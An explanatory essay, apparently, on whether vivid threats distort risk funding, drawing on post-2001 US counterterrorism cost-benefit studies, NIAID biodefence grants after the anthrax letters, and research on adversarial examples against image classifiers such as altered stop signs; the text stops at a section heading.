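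AI specialists seem harder to move than the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read texts about AI safety, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. By contrast, 79% of respondents in a small pilot by Wilson said three minutes of explanation had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks. This probably exaggerates the effect, because they were reporting their own change of mind just after an explanation meant to inform them.

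*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, compared with the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random. Specialists in weapons and cyberattacks also put them near the top for severity, which is some evidence against critics who might see the result as a sign that dramatic misuse dominates experts' thinking.

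The mismatch was clearer for overreliance and unsafe use, which covers people trusting AI systems too much. It ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th for severity. The study suggests that some risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind more easily than their severity warrants. If that explains the mismatch, a fairly mundane risk got more attention because it was easy to recall.

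### Concern can grow while a budget stays fixed

Limited budgets matter even if Mowshowitz is right that worries reinforce each other. A person can become more worried about both extinction and medical errors on the same day, but a fund with $10 million can't spend an extra million on each.

Suppose the staff of a foundation rate their concern about AI catastrophe at 4 out of 10 and their concern about ordinary harms at 6, and divide $10 million in the same proportion. A dramatic report then raises the first rating to 5 and the second to 6.2. Although both ratings have risen, the share for ordinary harms falls from 60% to about 55%, which reduces funding for work on them by about $460,000. To keep that funding at $6 million, the foundation would have to increase its total budget to about $10.8 million. In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe also raised both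 ratings, with a larger increase for catastrophe.

A shift of this size would do little damage if the original split was close to the best one. Work on ordinary AI harms might also lose no funding if the warnings brought in new donors or the foundation took the extra money from work on malaria or schools.

Time is harder to expand than money. The organisers of a summit with four roundtables on risk can give ordinary harms more time only by adding sessions or dropping something else. A legislature has a fixed number of days before it adjourns. A researcher who spends Monday to Thursday testing whether a model will help with a bioweapon has only Friday left to test its medical advice. A government can hire more testers to get more done, but it has to find and train them first.

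None of these studies measured how professionals allocate grants. An experiment could test this by asking grant-makers to divide a fixed sum between AI projects after reading either a dramatic scenario or a plain summary of the same facts. If some grant-makers could also request a larger total or take money from other causes, the results would show whether the scenario increased funding for AI safety or only shifted existing funding between projects.

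## Did fear of terrorism distort security spending?

On 11 September 2001 hijackers seized four American airliners, flew two of them into the World Trade Center in New York and killed about 3,000 people. The attacks were malicious and vivid, and the officials who responded were dividing real budgets. By 2010 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic counterterrorism than before the attacks.

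The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart have argued in a series of papers that this increase was far too large. Mueller is a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and the conclusion fits its preference for smaller government. But their method is simple, and anyone who distrusts their assumptions can redo the calculation with different ones.

### How many attacks would justify the spending?

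Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, treat a security measure as worth its cost if

p × L × R > C

Here p is the number of attacks that would succeed each year without any security, L is the loss from each attack, R is the share of that loss the measure prevents, and C is the measure's yearly cost. The hardest of these to estimate is p, so they turn the formula round and calculate how large p would have to be for the measure to break even:

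p = C / (L × R)

Officials can then ask whether attacks would be that frequent. When p is well below one, it is roughly the chance of an attack in a given year.

The $75 billion consists of about $50 billion in extra federal spending, $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion from states and cities. It leaves out private security and the time passengers lose in airport queues. Mueller and Stewart assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public prevent 50% of the losses from terrorism and that the new spending prevents another 45%, so that only 5% remains. Nobody had measured these percentages, but they chose them to favour the spending. They put the damage from a typical attack at $100 million, about what they think a failed car bomb in New York's Times Square could have done in 2010. The break-even number is then

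$75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

Mueller and Stewart write that the new spending would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day, to justify its cost. By their formula, however, it would have to prevent only 750 of them. Older measures and public vigilance would stop another 833, and 83 would succeed. The 750 attacks would have done $75 billion of damage, which equals the cost of the new spending.

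The table repeats the calculation for larger attacks. The last column follows from the assumption that 5% of attacks get through.

| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks needed to break even | Attacks that would still succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Times Square car bomb | 1,667 a year | 83 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 | 33 a year | 5 every 3 years |
| $200 billion | Attacks of September 2001 | 5 every 6 years | 1 every 24 years |
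| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb in central New York | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 600 years |

### Could the spending have worked?

Few people died in terrorist attacks in the United States in the years after 2001, as we would expect if security measures were working. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, counted 54 cases in twelve years in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the country. The terrorists killed 19 people.

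This record makes it very hard to justify the spending as a defense against small attacks. If the new measures had stopped just enough Times Square-type bombs to cover their cost, about 83 such bombs should still have gone off every year. A defender of the budget would have to believe that the measures stopped at least 750 a year and missed almost none.

The record after 2001 is much weaker evidence about whether the United States needed protection from another attack on that year's scale. If the spending had prevented just enough such attacks to pay for itself, one would still succeed every 24 years on average, and there would be about a 60% chance of seeing none in twelve years.

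Some officials claimed to have stopped plots that they could not reveal. Mueller and Stewart doubt that the authorities kept only the major plots secret, since police agencies usually publicised their successes. The journalist Dana Priest asked officials to describe foiled plots, even in general terms, and received no descriptions. Security may also have deterred people from plotting. Mueller and Stewart reply that a committed terrorist could easily have found an unguarded target, and that there were few plots even in the months before the new measures were in place.

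Terrorist attacks vary so much in size that averages from a few quiet years can mislead. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset and colleagues found that the death tolls of severe attacks worldwide roughly follow a power law, in which attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. Under this pattern, only 4% of the attacks that kill at least ten people kill a hundred or more, but in the long run these account for about 40% of the deaths.

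Mueller and Stewart note that the 2001 attacks killed seven times as many people as any other terrorist attack in history, and they lean towards treating the attacks as an aberration. Clauset and Ryan Woodard estimated in 2013 that there had been an 11% to 35% chance of at least one attack that deadly somewhere in the world since 1968. If so, the 2001 attacks were not an aberration. But that chance, over about forty years, still amounts to only one such attack every 90 to 350 years worldwide, while justifying the spending would require five every six years in the United States alone.

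A nuclear attack could justify the budget more easily. A footnote in Mueller and Stewart's *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) recounts that when an intelligence analyst could not rule out that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance of it, the government had to act as though it were true. On Mueller and Stewart's figures, a 1% yearly chance of a $5 trillion explosion would justify spending $22.5 billion a year (0.01 × $5 trillion × 0.45), less than a third of the actual increase. Treating the 1% chance as a certainty would multiply the justified spending by 100. Mueller and Stewart add that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend the money on preventing nuclear terrorism, not on general protection.

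Insurance prices give another estimate of the danger. In 2009 a typical firm paid $9,541 a year to insure a $303 million property against terrorism. Mueller and Stewart calculate from this that insurers put the chance of an attack on such a property below 1 in 30,000 a year. But the government had promised to share large terrorism losses, so insurers could charge less than the full risk would require.

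Indirect losses are large, but the formula already includes many of them. Mueller and Stewart attribute $200 billion in losses to the 2001 attacks, including $20 billion for lives and $30 billion for physical damage. Most of the rest is lost economic output. The total excludes the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. If an attack would set off another war as expensive as the one in Iraq, the security spending would break even only if, without it, roughly one such attack would succeed every thirty years, the same rate as for a nuclear bomb. Mueller and Stewart reply that the spending did not replace war, because the United States increased its security budget and also went to war. Not every attack causes such wide damage. In 2009, a gunman killed 13 people at Fort Hood, a Texas army base, with little effect on the economy.

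### Cockpit doors and air marshals

A security budget can be too large overall and still contain excellent measures. Mueller and Stewart calculate that the FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget would break even if terrorists would otherwise carry out one attack on the scale of September 11, 2001, every 60 years, assuming the FBI removes 90% of the danger. They think some people would find that rate plausible enough to justify the spending.

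Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures*, compared two defences against hijackings like those of 2001. Airlines had fitted reinforced cockpit doors, which cost about $40 million a year. The government had expanded its force of air marshals, armed officers who travel among the passengers, which cost about $900 million a year, including their free seats.

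They assumed that without the new security, hijackers would repeat the 2001 attacks once every ten years, killing an average of 300 people a year. Checks before boarding would prevent half of these deaths. They credited the other half equally to passengers who fight back, cockpit doors and air marshals, or 16.67% each. But marshals travel on no more than about one flight in ten, so their share fell to 1.67%.

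| | Cockpit doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $40 million | $900 million |
| Share of deaths prevented | 16.67% | 1.67% |
| Lives saved a year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180 million |

American regulators usually accept spending $1 million to $10 million per life saved. Reinforced cockpit doors would meet that standard even if they prevented only 1.33% of the deaths. Air marshals cover one flight in ten, so even if they were the only defence that worked, each life saved would cost $30 million, which is well above the limit.

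The equal shares and the rate of one attack every ten years are both guesses. But an official would not need to know the rate to see that doors were the better purchase. If hijackers would strike only once a century, the cost per life saved would rise tenfold for both measures, to $8 million for doors and $1.8 billion for marshals.

Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, repeated the analysis with economic losses included. Air marshals, who by then cost $1.2 billion a year, would break even only if more than two hijackings a year would otherwise succeed. A light barrier that the crew pulls across the aisle whenever a pilot opens the cockpit door would cost $13.5 million a year for all American airliners. It would pay for itself if one attack every 200 years would otherwise succeed.

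### Security theatre and movie plots

The security expert Bruce Schneier popularised the term "security theatre" for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. He also coined "movie-plot threat" for a detailed story about one particular attack. A country that defends itself against one such plot wastes its money if the attackers choose another. Schneier would rather pay for intelligence and investigation, which can catch a group whatever it is planning, and for emergency services, which can help after any attack.

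Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, published a scenario of this kind in *The Atlantic* in 2005. He imagined gunmen in casinos and shopping malls that year, bombs on trains in 2006, missiles fired at airliners in 2007 and devastating cyberattacks in 2008. A government preparing for these exact attacks would have needed guards at every mall and missile defences on every airliner. One good informant inside the group could have stopped all of them. By 2010 Clarke was warning against procedures that were little more than security theatre.

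Mueller and Stewart make a similar comparison using actual budgets, noting that air marshals and full-body airport scanners together cost almost as much as all the FBI's counterterrorism work. The scanners deal only with weapons and explosives that people carry onto aircraft, while the FBI can investigate any plot and move its agents when the danger changes.

Cockpit doors are an exception to Schneier's rule. They do little except prevent hijackings, and hijackers could switch to bombs, but the doors are worth having because they are very cheap and the attack they block is very destructive. A narrow defence can be worth buying if it costs little and the attackers' next-best option would do much less damage.

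Attackers may also switch plots less readily than theorists expect. The political scientist Michael Kenney interviewed officials and studied court records in Spain and Britain, and found that Islamist militants there planned badly, made many mistakes and learned slowly. James Loy, a former deputy secretary of homeland security, argued that stronger cockpit doors had led terrorists to turn to shoe bombs. But Mueller and Stewart point out that few aircraft had the new doors when a passenger tried to set off a shoe bomb in December 2001.

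Schneier also objects that planning around the worst imaginable outcome can support opposite policies. A new nuclear power station might melt down, but without it a country might run out of electricity and collapse into anarchy. Someone who ignores how likely each disaster is has no way to decide whether to build the station.

### Deaths on the road

Fear after the attacks also seems to have led people into greater danger. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) examines whether Americans who avoided flying died on the roads instead. It reports that air travel in the last three months of 2001 was between 12% and 20% lower than in the same months of 2000. Driving on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance traffic, rose by 5.2% over the same period, compared with 1% earlier in 2001.

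Gigerenzer compared each month's fatal crashes with the average for that month from 1996 to 2000. He raised this baseline by nine crashes a month because 2001 had already been slightly worse than average before the attacks. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is 1,595 additional deaths, six times the number of passengers who died on the four hijacked planes.

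*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimates that travellers' response to the attacks caused 327 driving deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total, after controlling for long-term trends, weather, road conditions and other factors. Gigerenzer's figures imply about 112 a month for the last three months of 2001, about a third of that monthly estimate. Both sets of figures still suggest that far more people died on the roads because of the attacks than died aboard the planes.

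Neither method can follow individual travellers who cancelled a flight and drove. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, an earlier paper by Gigerenzer, drew a comment asking whether he had committed the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring what individuals did from figures for a whole population. State figures give his explanation some support, because driving increased more in states close to New York and in those with more miles of highway per resident. But deaths per mile driven also rose by about 4% in late 2001, so more driving was probably not the only cause of the extra deaths. Some drivers may have been too stressed to drive well.

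Fear may not have been the only reason people stopped flying. Daniel Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) that he and his colleagues could not distinguish the effect of fear from that of the hassle of airport security. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, estimated the effect of screening checked baggage by using the fact that airports introduced it at different times. Screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6% on all flights and by about 9% on flights from the fifty busiest airports. In Gigerenzer's data, however, road deaths returned to normal after a year, even though the security checks remained. This suggests that fear caused much of the early increase in road deaths, unless travellers got used to the queues.

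These deaths are the best argument for security theatre. If a useless but comforting measure had persuaded all the frightened travellers to fly, it might have saved about 1,600 lives. At roughly $6.5 million per life, a common value in American policy, that would have been worth about $10 billion. But baggage screening, a very visible measure, appears to have driven passengers away. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that delays and costs from airport security cause 500 or more extra road deaths a year.

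Spaniards reacted differently when terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid in March 2004, killing about 200 people. They took fewer trains for two months, but this did no comparable harm because they did not drive more, which would have been more dangerous. Road deaths fell. Gigerenzer suggests this was because Spain has less of a car culture, better public transport and longer experience of terrorism.

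### Bias or blame?

Officials may have overspent because the attacks distorted their judgment, or because overspending was safer for their careers. The journalist James Fallows observed that politicians who demand more security can never be proved wrong. If no attack comes, they can say that the measures worked, and if one does, they can say that the country needed more. Politicians who cut spending will get the blame for any later attack.

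Suppose an official knows that a $100 million measure would remove a 1% chance of a $1 billion attack. The measure would prevent $10 million of damage on average, so taxpayers would lose $90 million. But hardly anyone would notice the waste, whereas refusing the measure would leave a 1% chance of an attack that ends the official's career. The official could therefore choose the measure even after judging the danger perfectly, and better estimates, which can correct a bias, would not change that choice.

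Bad information was a third cause of some of the early spending. Soon after the attacks, intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives might be in the United States. Anyone who believed that estimate would have had good reason to spend heavily. By 2005 the FBI had not found a single true al-Qaeda cell there, but the budget stayed high.

The Department of Homeland Security, created after the attacks, also had poor methods for weighing probability. According to a congressional analysis that Mueller and Stewart describe, the department often scored possible targets by adding up to 80 points for vulnerability and the consequences of an attack to up to 20 points for its likelihood. A target with 80 points for vulnerability and consequences and none for likelihood would therefore outrank one with 50 and 20, even though it had no chance of being attacked. Because probability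 neglect was built into the scoring system, even an official who felt no fear would produce the same ranking.

At the request of Congress, a committee of scientists examined the department's methods for the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The committee judged the department's models of earthquakes, floods and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, but found none of its other risk analyses adequate for making decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable. It recommended outside reviews, better documentation and models in which attackers respond to defences.

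The contrast with natural disasters could mean that fear of terrorists clouded the department's thinking, but it could also reflect the difficulty of analysing terrorism. The committee pointed out that there are few past attacks to learn from and that the adversary may adapt. At least one of the department's errors also understated the danger. Its analysts paid little attention to an attack's wider effects on the economy and on people's behaviour, which may be what terrorists most want.

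The committee advised against simply multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences to estimate terrorism risk, since these depend on one another when attackers adapt to defences. This warning also applies to Mueller and Stewart, whose formula multiplies in much the same way. They reply that many terrorists choose targets so haphazardly that defenders can treat the choice as almost random. That may be true of amateurs with homemade bombs, but it is less convincing for the organised groups that could carry out another attack like those of 2001.

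The department also passed up chances to find out whether its spending was worthwhile. When government auditors asked for a cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the department agreed that a study would help but said it would be a significant burden. Mueller and Stewart think a few analysts could have done it within a year. An agency has little reason to fund such studies if it will never suffer for overspending.

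Officials may also have exaggerated the political danger. A Cato Institute policy analysis argued that decision-makers were too afraid of how people would react if they relaxed ineffective measures. Mueller and Stewart estimate that Britain spends proportionately much less than half as much as the United States on homeland security, though it seems to face a greater threat from within, and its politicians don't appear to suffer for it. After a bomber killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, President Reagan eventually withdrew the troops and still won re-election. If officials overestimated the chance that an attack would end their careers, then bias and self-interest together distorted spending.

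Safety spending can be this wasteful even without an attacker or a gripping story. Stewart and Mueller list the cost per life saved of dozens of American regulations, in 1995 dollars. Seat belt and airbag rules cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a 1990 rule on waste from wood-preserving chemicals cost $6.8 trillion, which implies that it was likely to save almost nobody. The figure for air marshals, $180 million, is far lower than that. A very poor return on safety spending therefore does not by itself show that fear of terrorists caused it.

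### What applies to research budgets

Mueller and Stewart have less evidence about what the country gave up to fund homeland security. By 2008 the United States was spending $15 billion more on it than on fighting all crime. They suspect that the focus on terrorism allowed more crime and left the country less prepared for Hurricane Katrina, but they estimate neither effect. They also cite an estimate that spending $2 billion on vaccination and nutrition could save more than 1.5 million lives, mostly outside the United States. That would be a far better use of the money, but nothing suggests that Congress would otherwise have spent it that way.

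A research funder can use the same break-even formula. Suppose a $10 million project would reduce the chance of an AI-assisted attack by 1% of its current level for one year, and the attack would do $200 billion of damage. The project pays for itself if the yearly chance of the attack is at least 0.5% ($10 million / ($200 billion × 0.01)). If the project would reduce the chance by only 0.1% of its current level, the yearly chance would have to be at least 5%. Engineers can test whether a cockpit door keeps intruders out, but researchers seldom know beforehand whether a project will discover anything, so a funder may be as unsure about how much the project would reduce the risk as about how likely the attack is.

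Projects that address the same danger are easier to compare, as cockpit doors and air marshals were. A funder could rank two safeguards against AI-assisted bioweapons without knowing how likely such an attack is, but would need to estimate that likelihood to choose between one of those safeguards and a study of faulty medical software.

The conclusion about the $75 billion does not apply to a young field of research. Mueller and Stewart assume that governments adopt the cheapest and most effective measures first, so most of the waste should be in the later spending. Early research on a vivid danger could therefore be more like the cockpit doors, which were worth their cost, than the air marshals, which were not. Research results can also remain useful for years, whereas a marshal protects only the flights he or she is on.

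The incentive to avoid blame probably carries over to AI safety research, though more strongly for some funders than for others. People would blame an AI company far more for a model that helped terrorists than for a research grant that achieved nothing, and a government agency faces much the same risk. A private foundation has no voters or customers to lose, so it should be freer to ignore an unlikely threat, although its staff may still worry about their reputations.

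Past attacks are a weaker guide to AI misuse than to ordinary terrorism. Mueller and Stewart challenge anyone who expects much more destructive terrorism to explain why terrorists would suddenly become more capable. Mueller and Stewart had decades of attacks to draw on, and the plotters they describe usually failed because they lacked skill. An AI model that gave unskilled people expert help could remove the weakness that had kept the damage small.

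## Have vivid threats redirected scientific research before?

The US government also responded to the terrorism of 2001 by funding research. A week after the September attacks, someone began posting letters that contained spores of the anthrax bacterium, which can kill people who inhale them. The letters killed five people and sickened 17 more (Undark, 2020). Much of the research money that followed went to the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. NIAID's budget for biodefence, or protection against biological weapons, rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2004.

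### The microbiologists' letter

In March 2005, *Science* published an open letter to Elias Zerhouni, the director of NIH. Richard Ebright, a microbiologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter, and 758 scientists signed it. Enserink and Kaiser (2005), in *Has Biodefense Gone Overboard?*, summarised their complaint as being that large sums were going to research on exotic agents that hardly threatened anyone's health, while research on "mundane pathogens" was neglected. Critics now make a very similar complaint about AI safety.

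The letter gives grant counts for three kinds of microbe, including model organisms, which biologists study to learn how cells work in general. The last column compares yearly averages because the second period was eight months shorter than the first.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001 to January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon agents, such as anthrax and plague | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
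| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Other model organisms | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

UCSF (2005) reported that the petition's signatories thought work on tuberculosis and antibiotic-resistant pneumonia was losing out. California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds* reported that all of them had received NIH grants or helped to award them. They knew the field well but also had a stake in its funding.

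### Was the money new?

Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, replied that the biodefence money was new and would otherwise have gone to other departments. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) stated that the administration had already decided to fund biodefence research and only had to choose whether NIH, the Department of Defense or the Department of Homeland Security would run it. It added that if NIH had not been chosen, it would have had about $1.5 billion less in 2003 and no extra money for tuberculosis.

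| NIAID | 2000 | 2001 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence budget | $33m | $42m | $1,162m | $1,600m | $1,658m |
| Budget for everything else | $1,744m | $1,999m | $2,445m | $2,542m | $2,646m |
| Biodefence research grants | 82 | 95 | 491 | 741 | 887 (estimate) |
| Other research grants | 3,168 | 3,242 | 3,478 | 3,376 | 3,280 (estimate) |

NIAID's non-biodefence budget grew by 52% between 2000 and 2005, about as fast as NIH's overall non-biodefence budget (50%). If biodefence had been taking money from other diseases, NIAID's non-biodefence budget should have grown more slowly than NIH's.

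The number of other grants did fall by 198 between 2003 and 2005, while biodefence grants rose by 396. NIAID blamed rising costs and a flat budget, and its figures support this. The average grant outside biodefence grew from about $426,000 to $495,000, so 9% more money paid for 6% fewer grants. Growth in NIH's overall budget had also slowed sharply, which would have hurt microbiologists even without the anthrax letters. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that a second protest letter that March, from 77 NIH scientists, avoided blaming biodefence. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both letters.

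NIAID also found faults in Ebright's counts. They covered grants reviewed by four panels, but by 2004 NIAID was using 30 panels for research on bacterial physiology alone, so a project that moved to a different panel could look as if it had been cut. Some of the change was relabelling, because general microbiology funds had paid for anthrax research before 2003. When the biodefence budget took over that research, it freed money for other microbes. NIAID's biodefence programme also covered drug-resistant tuberculosis, and NIAID's total spending on tuberculosis more than doubled between 2000 and 2004.

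NIAID rebutted the complaint about model organisms less convincingly. It listed increases for more than a dozen diseases and the microbes that cause them, but gave no figure for model organisms. It reported a rise in grants for bacterial physiology, but that total included biodefence projects. Basic research may therefore have declined even while research on common diseases grew.

Scientists' time probably shifted more than money did. In 2004 NIAID funded 316 biodefence applications, a success rate of 25.9%, and 845 others, a rate of 23.5%. These figures imply that about a quarter of applications were for biodefence, roughly 1,200 out of 4,800. Three years earlier, fewer than 3% of NIAID's research grants had been for biodefence. Some applicants had relabelled their existing work and others were new to research, but a microbiologist who took up plague had less time for earlier work. NIAID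 replied that the fields overlap, and that influenza researchers had helped with the SARS outbreak without harming influenza research.

### What the biodefence money bought

In October 2002 Fauci set a goal of producing a vaccine and two kinds of drug for each of about two dozen bioweapon diseases within ten years. Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath* reported in 2008 that none of these products was on the market yet. An anonymous scientist told the magazine that Fauci had said the White House demanded this goal and he accepted it to keep the work away from the other two departments. The story is secondhand, but it supports NIAID's claim that the government would have spent the money on biodefence anyway.

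The extra research also seems to have cost more per result. *Pathogen Security* describes a study in which Dias and colleagues counted papers per million dollars of funding before and after 2002. The number fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. For *Klebsiella*, a bacterium not covered by the new security rules, it fell only from 26 to 17. Diminishing returns could explain some of the difference, as could the security rules, the cost of equipping laboratories and a shift from writing papers to developing drugs.

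Some of the spending may have increased the danger. The FBI concluded that the letters came from Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's own biodefence institute, who killed himself in 2008 as the FBI prepared to charge him. Ebright estimated that the number of people and institutions with access to live bioweapon agents had by then grown 20- to 30-fold, to about 15,000 people at 400 institutions, and argued that each could be the source of another attack. NIH had announced plans for 20 times as much maximum-security laboratory space without working out how much it needed.

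The wider benefits took longer to appear. In an early comment in *Nature*, Fauci had promised "enormous benefits" against natural diseases. When monkeypox, now called mpox, spread in 2022, health authorities used smallpox vaccines against it, as Think Global Health's *Global Health Security Lessons from the U.S. Biodefense Response* recounts. The antiviral drug remdesivir began as a treatment for Ebola, which is listed as a possible bioweapon, and the US military supported some of the animal studies. It did no better than two antibody treatments in an Ebola trial, according to *The development of broad-spectrum antiviral medical countermeasures to treat viral hemorrhagic fevers*, but regulators later approved it for COVID-19. Biodefence was only partly responsible for the drug, since *Public Risk-Taking and Rewards During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found at least 20 public sources of funding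 for it.

People still disagree about how much this investment helped against COVID-19. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* (Johnson, White and Disbrow, 2022) credits decades of federal investment for the speed with which vaccines and treatments arrived, but also describes serious gaps in manufacturing and supply. Its authors' affiliations include the federal agency that develops such products. NIH's current leaders wrote that the agency's huge investments in preparing for pandemics had "failed to cope". The virologist Angela Rasmussen replied in Inside Medicine that NIH's vaccine researchers had been able to start work on an mRNA vaccine in January 2020. Both could be right, since a country can design a vaccine quickly and still run out of tests and masks. But NIH's leaders trace the investments they criticise to bird flu in 2003 and swine flu in 2009, so the dispute provides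 little evidence about the effects of the money that followed the anthrax letters.

The September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters clearly triggered the increase in biodefence spending. NIAID's biodefence budget grew 28-fold between 2001 and 2003, and NIAID itself attributed the growth to them. But vividness only partly explains the increase. The letters were also evidence that someone could obtain anthrax and would use it, and the Clinton administration had begun to strengthen biodefence in the late 1990s, before any such attack had happened. A funder reacting to a story about an AI-assisted plague has no comparable event to learn from.

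Whether the increase was a mistake depends on what else the government would have done with the money. The choice of targets looks poor, because a programme aimed at natural epidemics from the start could probably have produced many of the same benefits without putting so many people in contact with anthrax. But Congress might never have paid for such a programme. After ten years and about $60 billion of spending, experts still disagreed about whether it had been worthwhile, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Only about $12 billion of that went to programmes solely for biodefence, and much of the rest strengthened ordinary public health.

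Biodefence remained a research priority long after the panic had passed. In early 2026, about a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget still paid for work on biodefence and emerging diseases, according to Infection Control Today (2026). By then, NIH had told staff to remove the word "biodefense" from the institute's website.

### The altered stop sign

Scientists sometimes focus on a striking threat without a government directing them to. Around 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier, a program that names what a picture shows, give the wrong answer by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. Any input designed to make a machine learning model go wrong is called an adversarial example, but much of the research that followed dealt only with slightly altered images.

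The attacker starts with an image x that the model labels correctly as y, and looks for the change δ that makes

L(x + δ, y) as large as possible, while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε limits the size of the change. Typically, each pixel can change by at most 8 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, or about 3%. Such small changes can work because they add up across many pixels. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Shifting every pixel by 0.03 in the most damaging direction changes the total by 3 (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03). Shifting each pixel in a random direction instead typically changes the total by only about 0.03, because most of the shifts cancel out.

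In 2017, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues showed that stickers on a real stop sign could make a classifier misread it. The story of a self-driving car speeding through a junction because of a few stickers became perhaps the most common justification for research on defences.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked who would carry out an attack using adversarial examples. Four of the five worked at Google, including Ian Goodfellow, who had done much to start the field. They found that well over fifty papers on defences assumed the same attacker, who receives a randomly chosen image and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture, because the viewers don't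 mind. Spammers design their images from scratch, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything up to its face scanner.

They also compared the attacks in the research papers with easier ways to get the same result.

| Attacker's aim | Attack in the research | Easier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Make a car miss a stop sign | Design stickers that fool its software | Knock the sign over or put a bag on it |
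| Enter a building as someone else | Wear glasses that fool face recognition | Wear a disguise that also fools the guards |
| Avoid a traffic camera | Alter the number plate subtly | Cover it with fake mud or a reflective spray |
| Cash a cheque for too much | Fool the software that reads the amount | Forge the cheque |

Knocking over a stop sign works against every car in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Similar problems also arise by accident, because signs blow down in the wind, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs on them. A self-driving car has to cope with all of this, and one that can safely handle a missing stop sign is also much better protected against an attacker who hides one.

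### Defences that cause ordinary errors

Many defences made models less accurate on unaltered images. Suppose a defence raises a classifier's error rate on unaltered images from 4% to 10%, but lowers it on attacked images from 100% to 50%. It prevents more errors than it causes only if at least 11% of images come from attackers. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which one defence was worth using only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of cases, and another was never the best choice. Attacks on stop signs are rare, so a carmaker that adopted a defence like these would probably cause more accidents than it prevented.

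An attacker can also exploit the extra errors by submitting unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack", and every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it.

Gilmer and colleagues then tested the best defence available for a standard set of handwritten digits. Other researchers had tried to break it within the usual limits and failed. Gilmer and colleagues ignored those limits and changed only the background, which left each digit easy to read, and the defended model got every image wrong. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, typically within six attempts. The defence stopped one carefully specified attack but failed against much cruder ones, so Schneier's objection to movie-plot security applies here too.

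Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point, arguing that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. A rare mistake that an attacker can trigger at will may be worse than a common but unpredictable one. This is a good reason to study attacks, but it applies equally to simple ones such as knocking over the sign.

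### Tests on real cars

Later experiments mostly supported the critics. In drive-through tests with printed stop signs, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines* (2024) found that conspicuous alterations fooled classifiers more often than inconspicuous ones. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on four car models on the market. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, and the success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

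One likely reason is that these cars store a sign in memory once they detect it, so the stickers have to hide it every time the car checks. If they work 90% of the time and the car makes 20 independent checks, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is only 12% (0.9^20). The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. Even a fake sign that works on 10% of checks would have an 88% chance of being detected at least once in 20 checks. Two of the 30 combinations did work reliably, so the threat was real, though exaggerated.

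### Why so many researchers chose the problem

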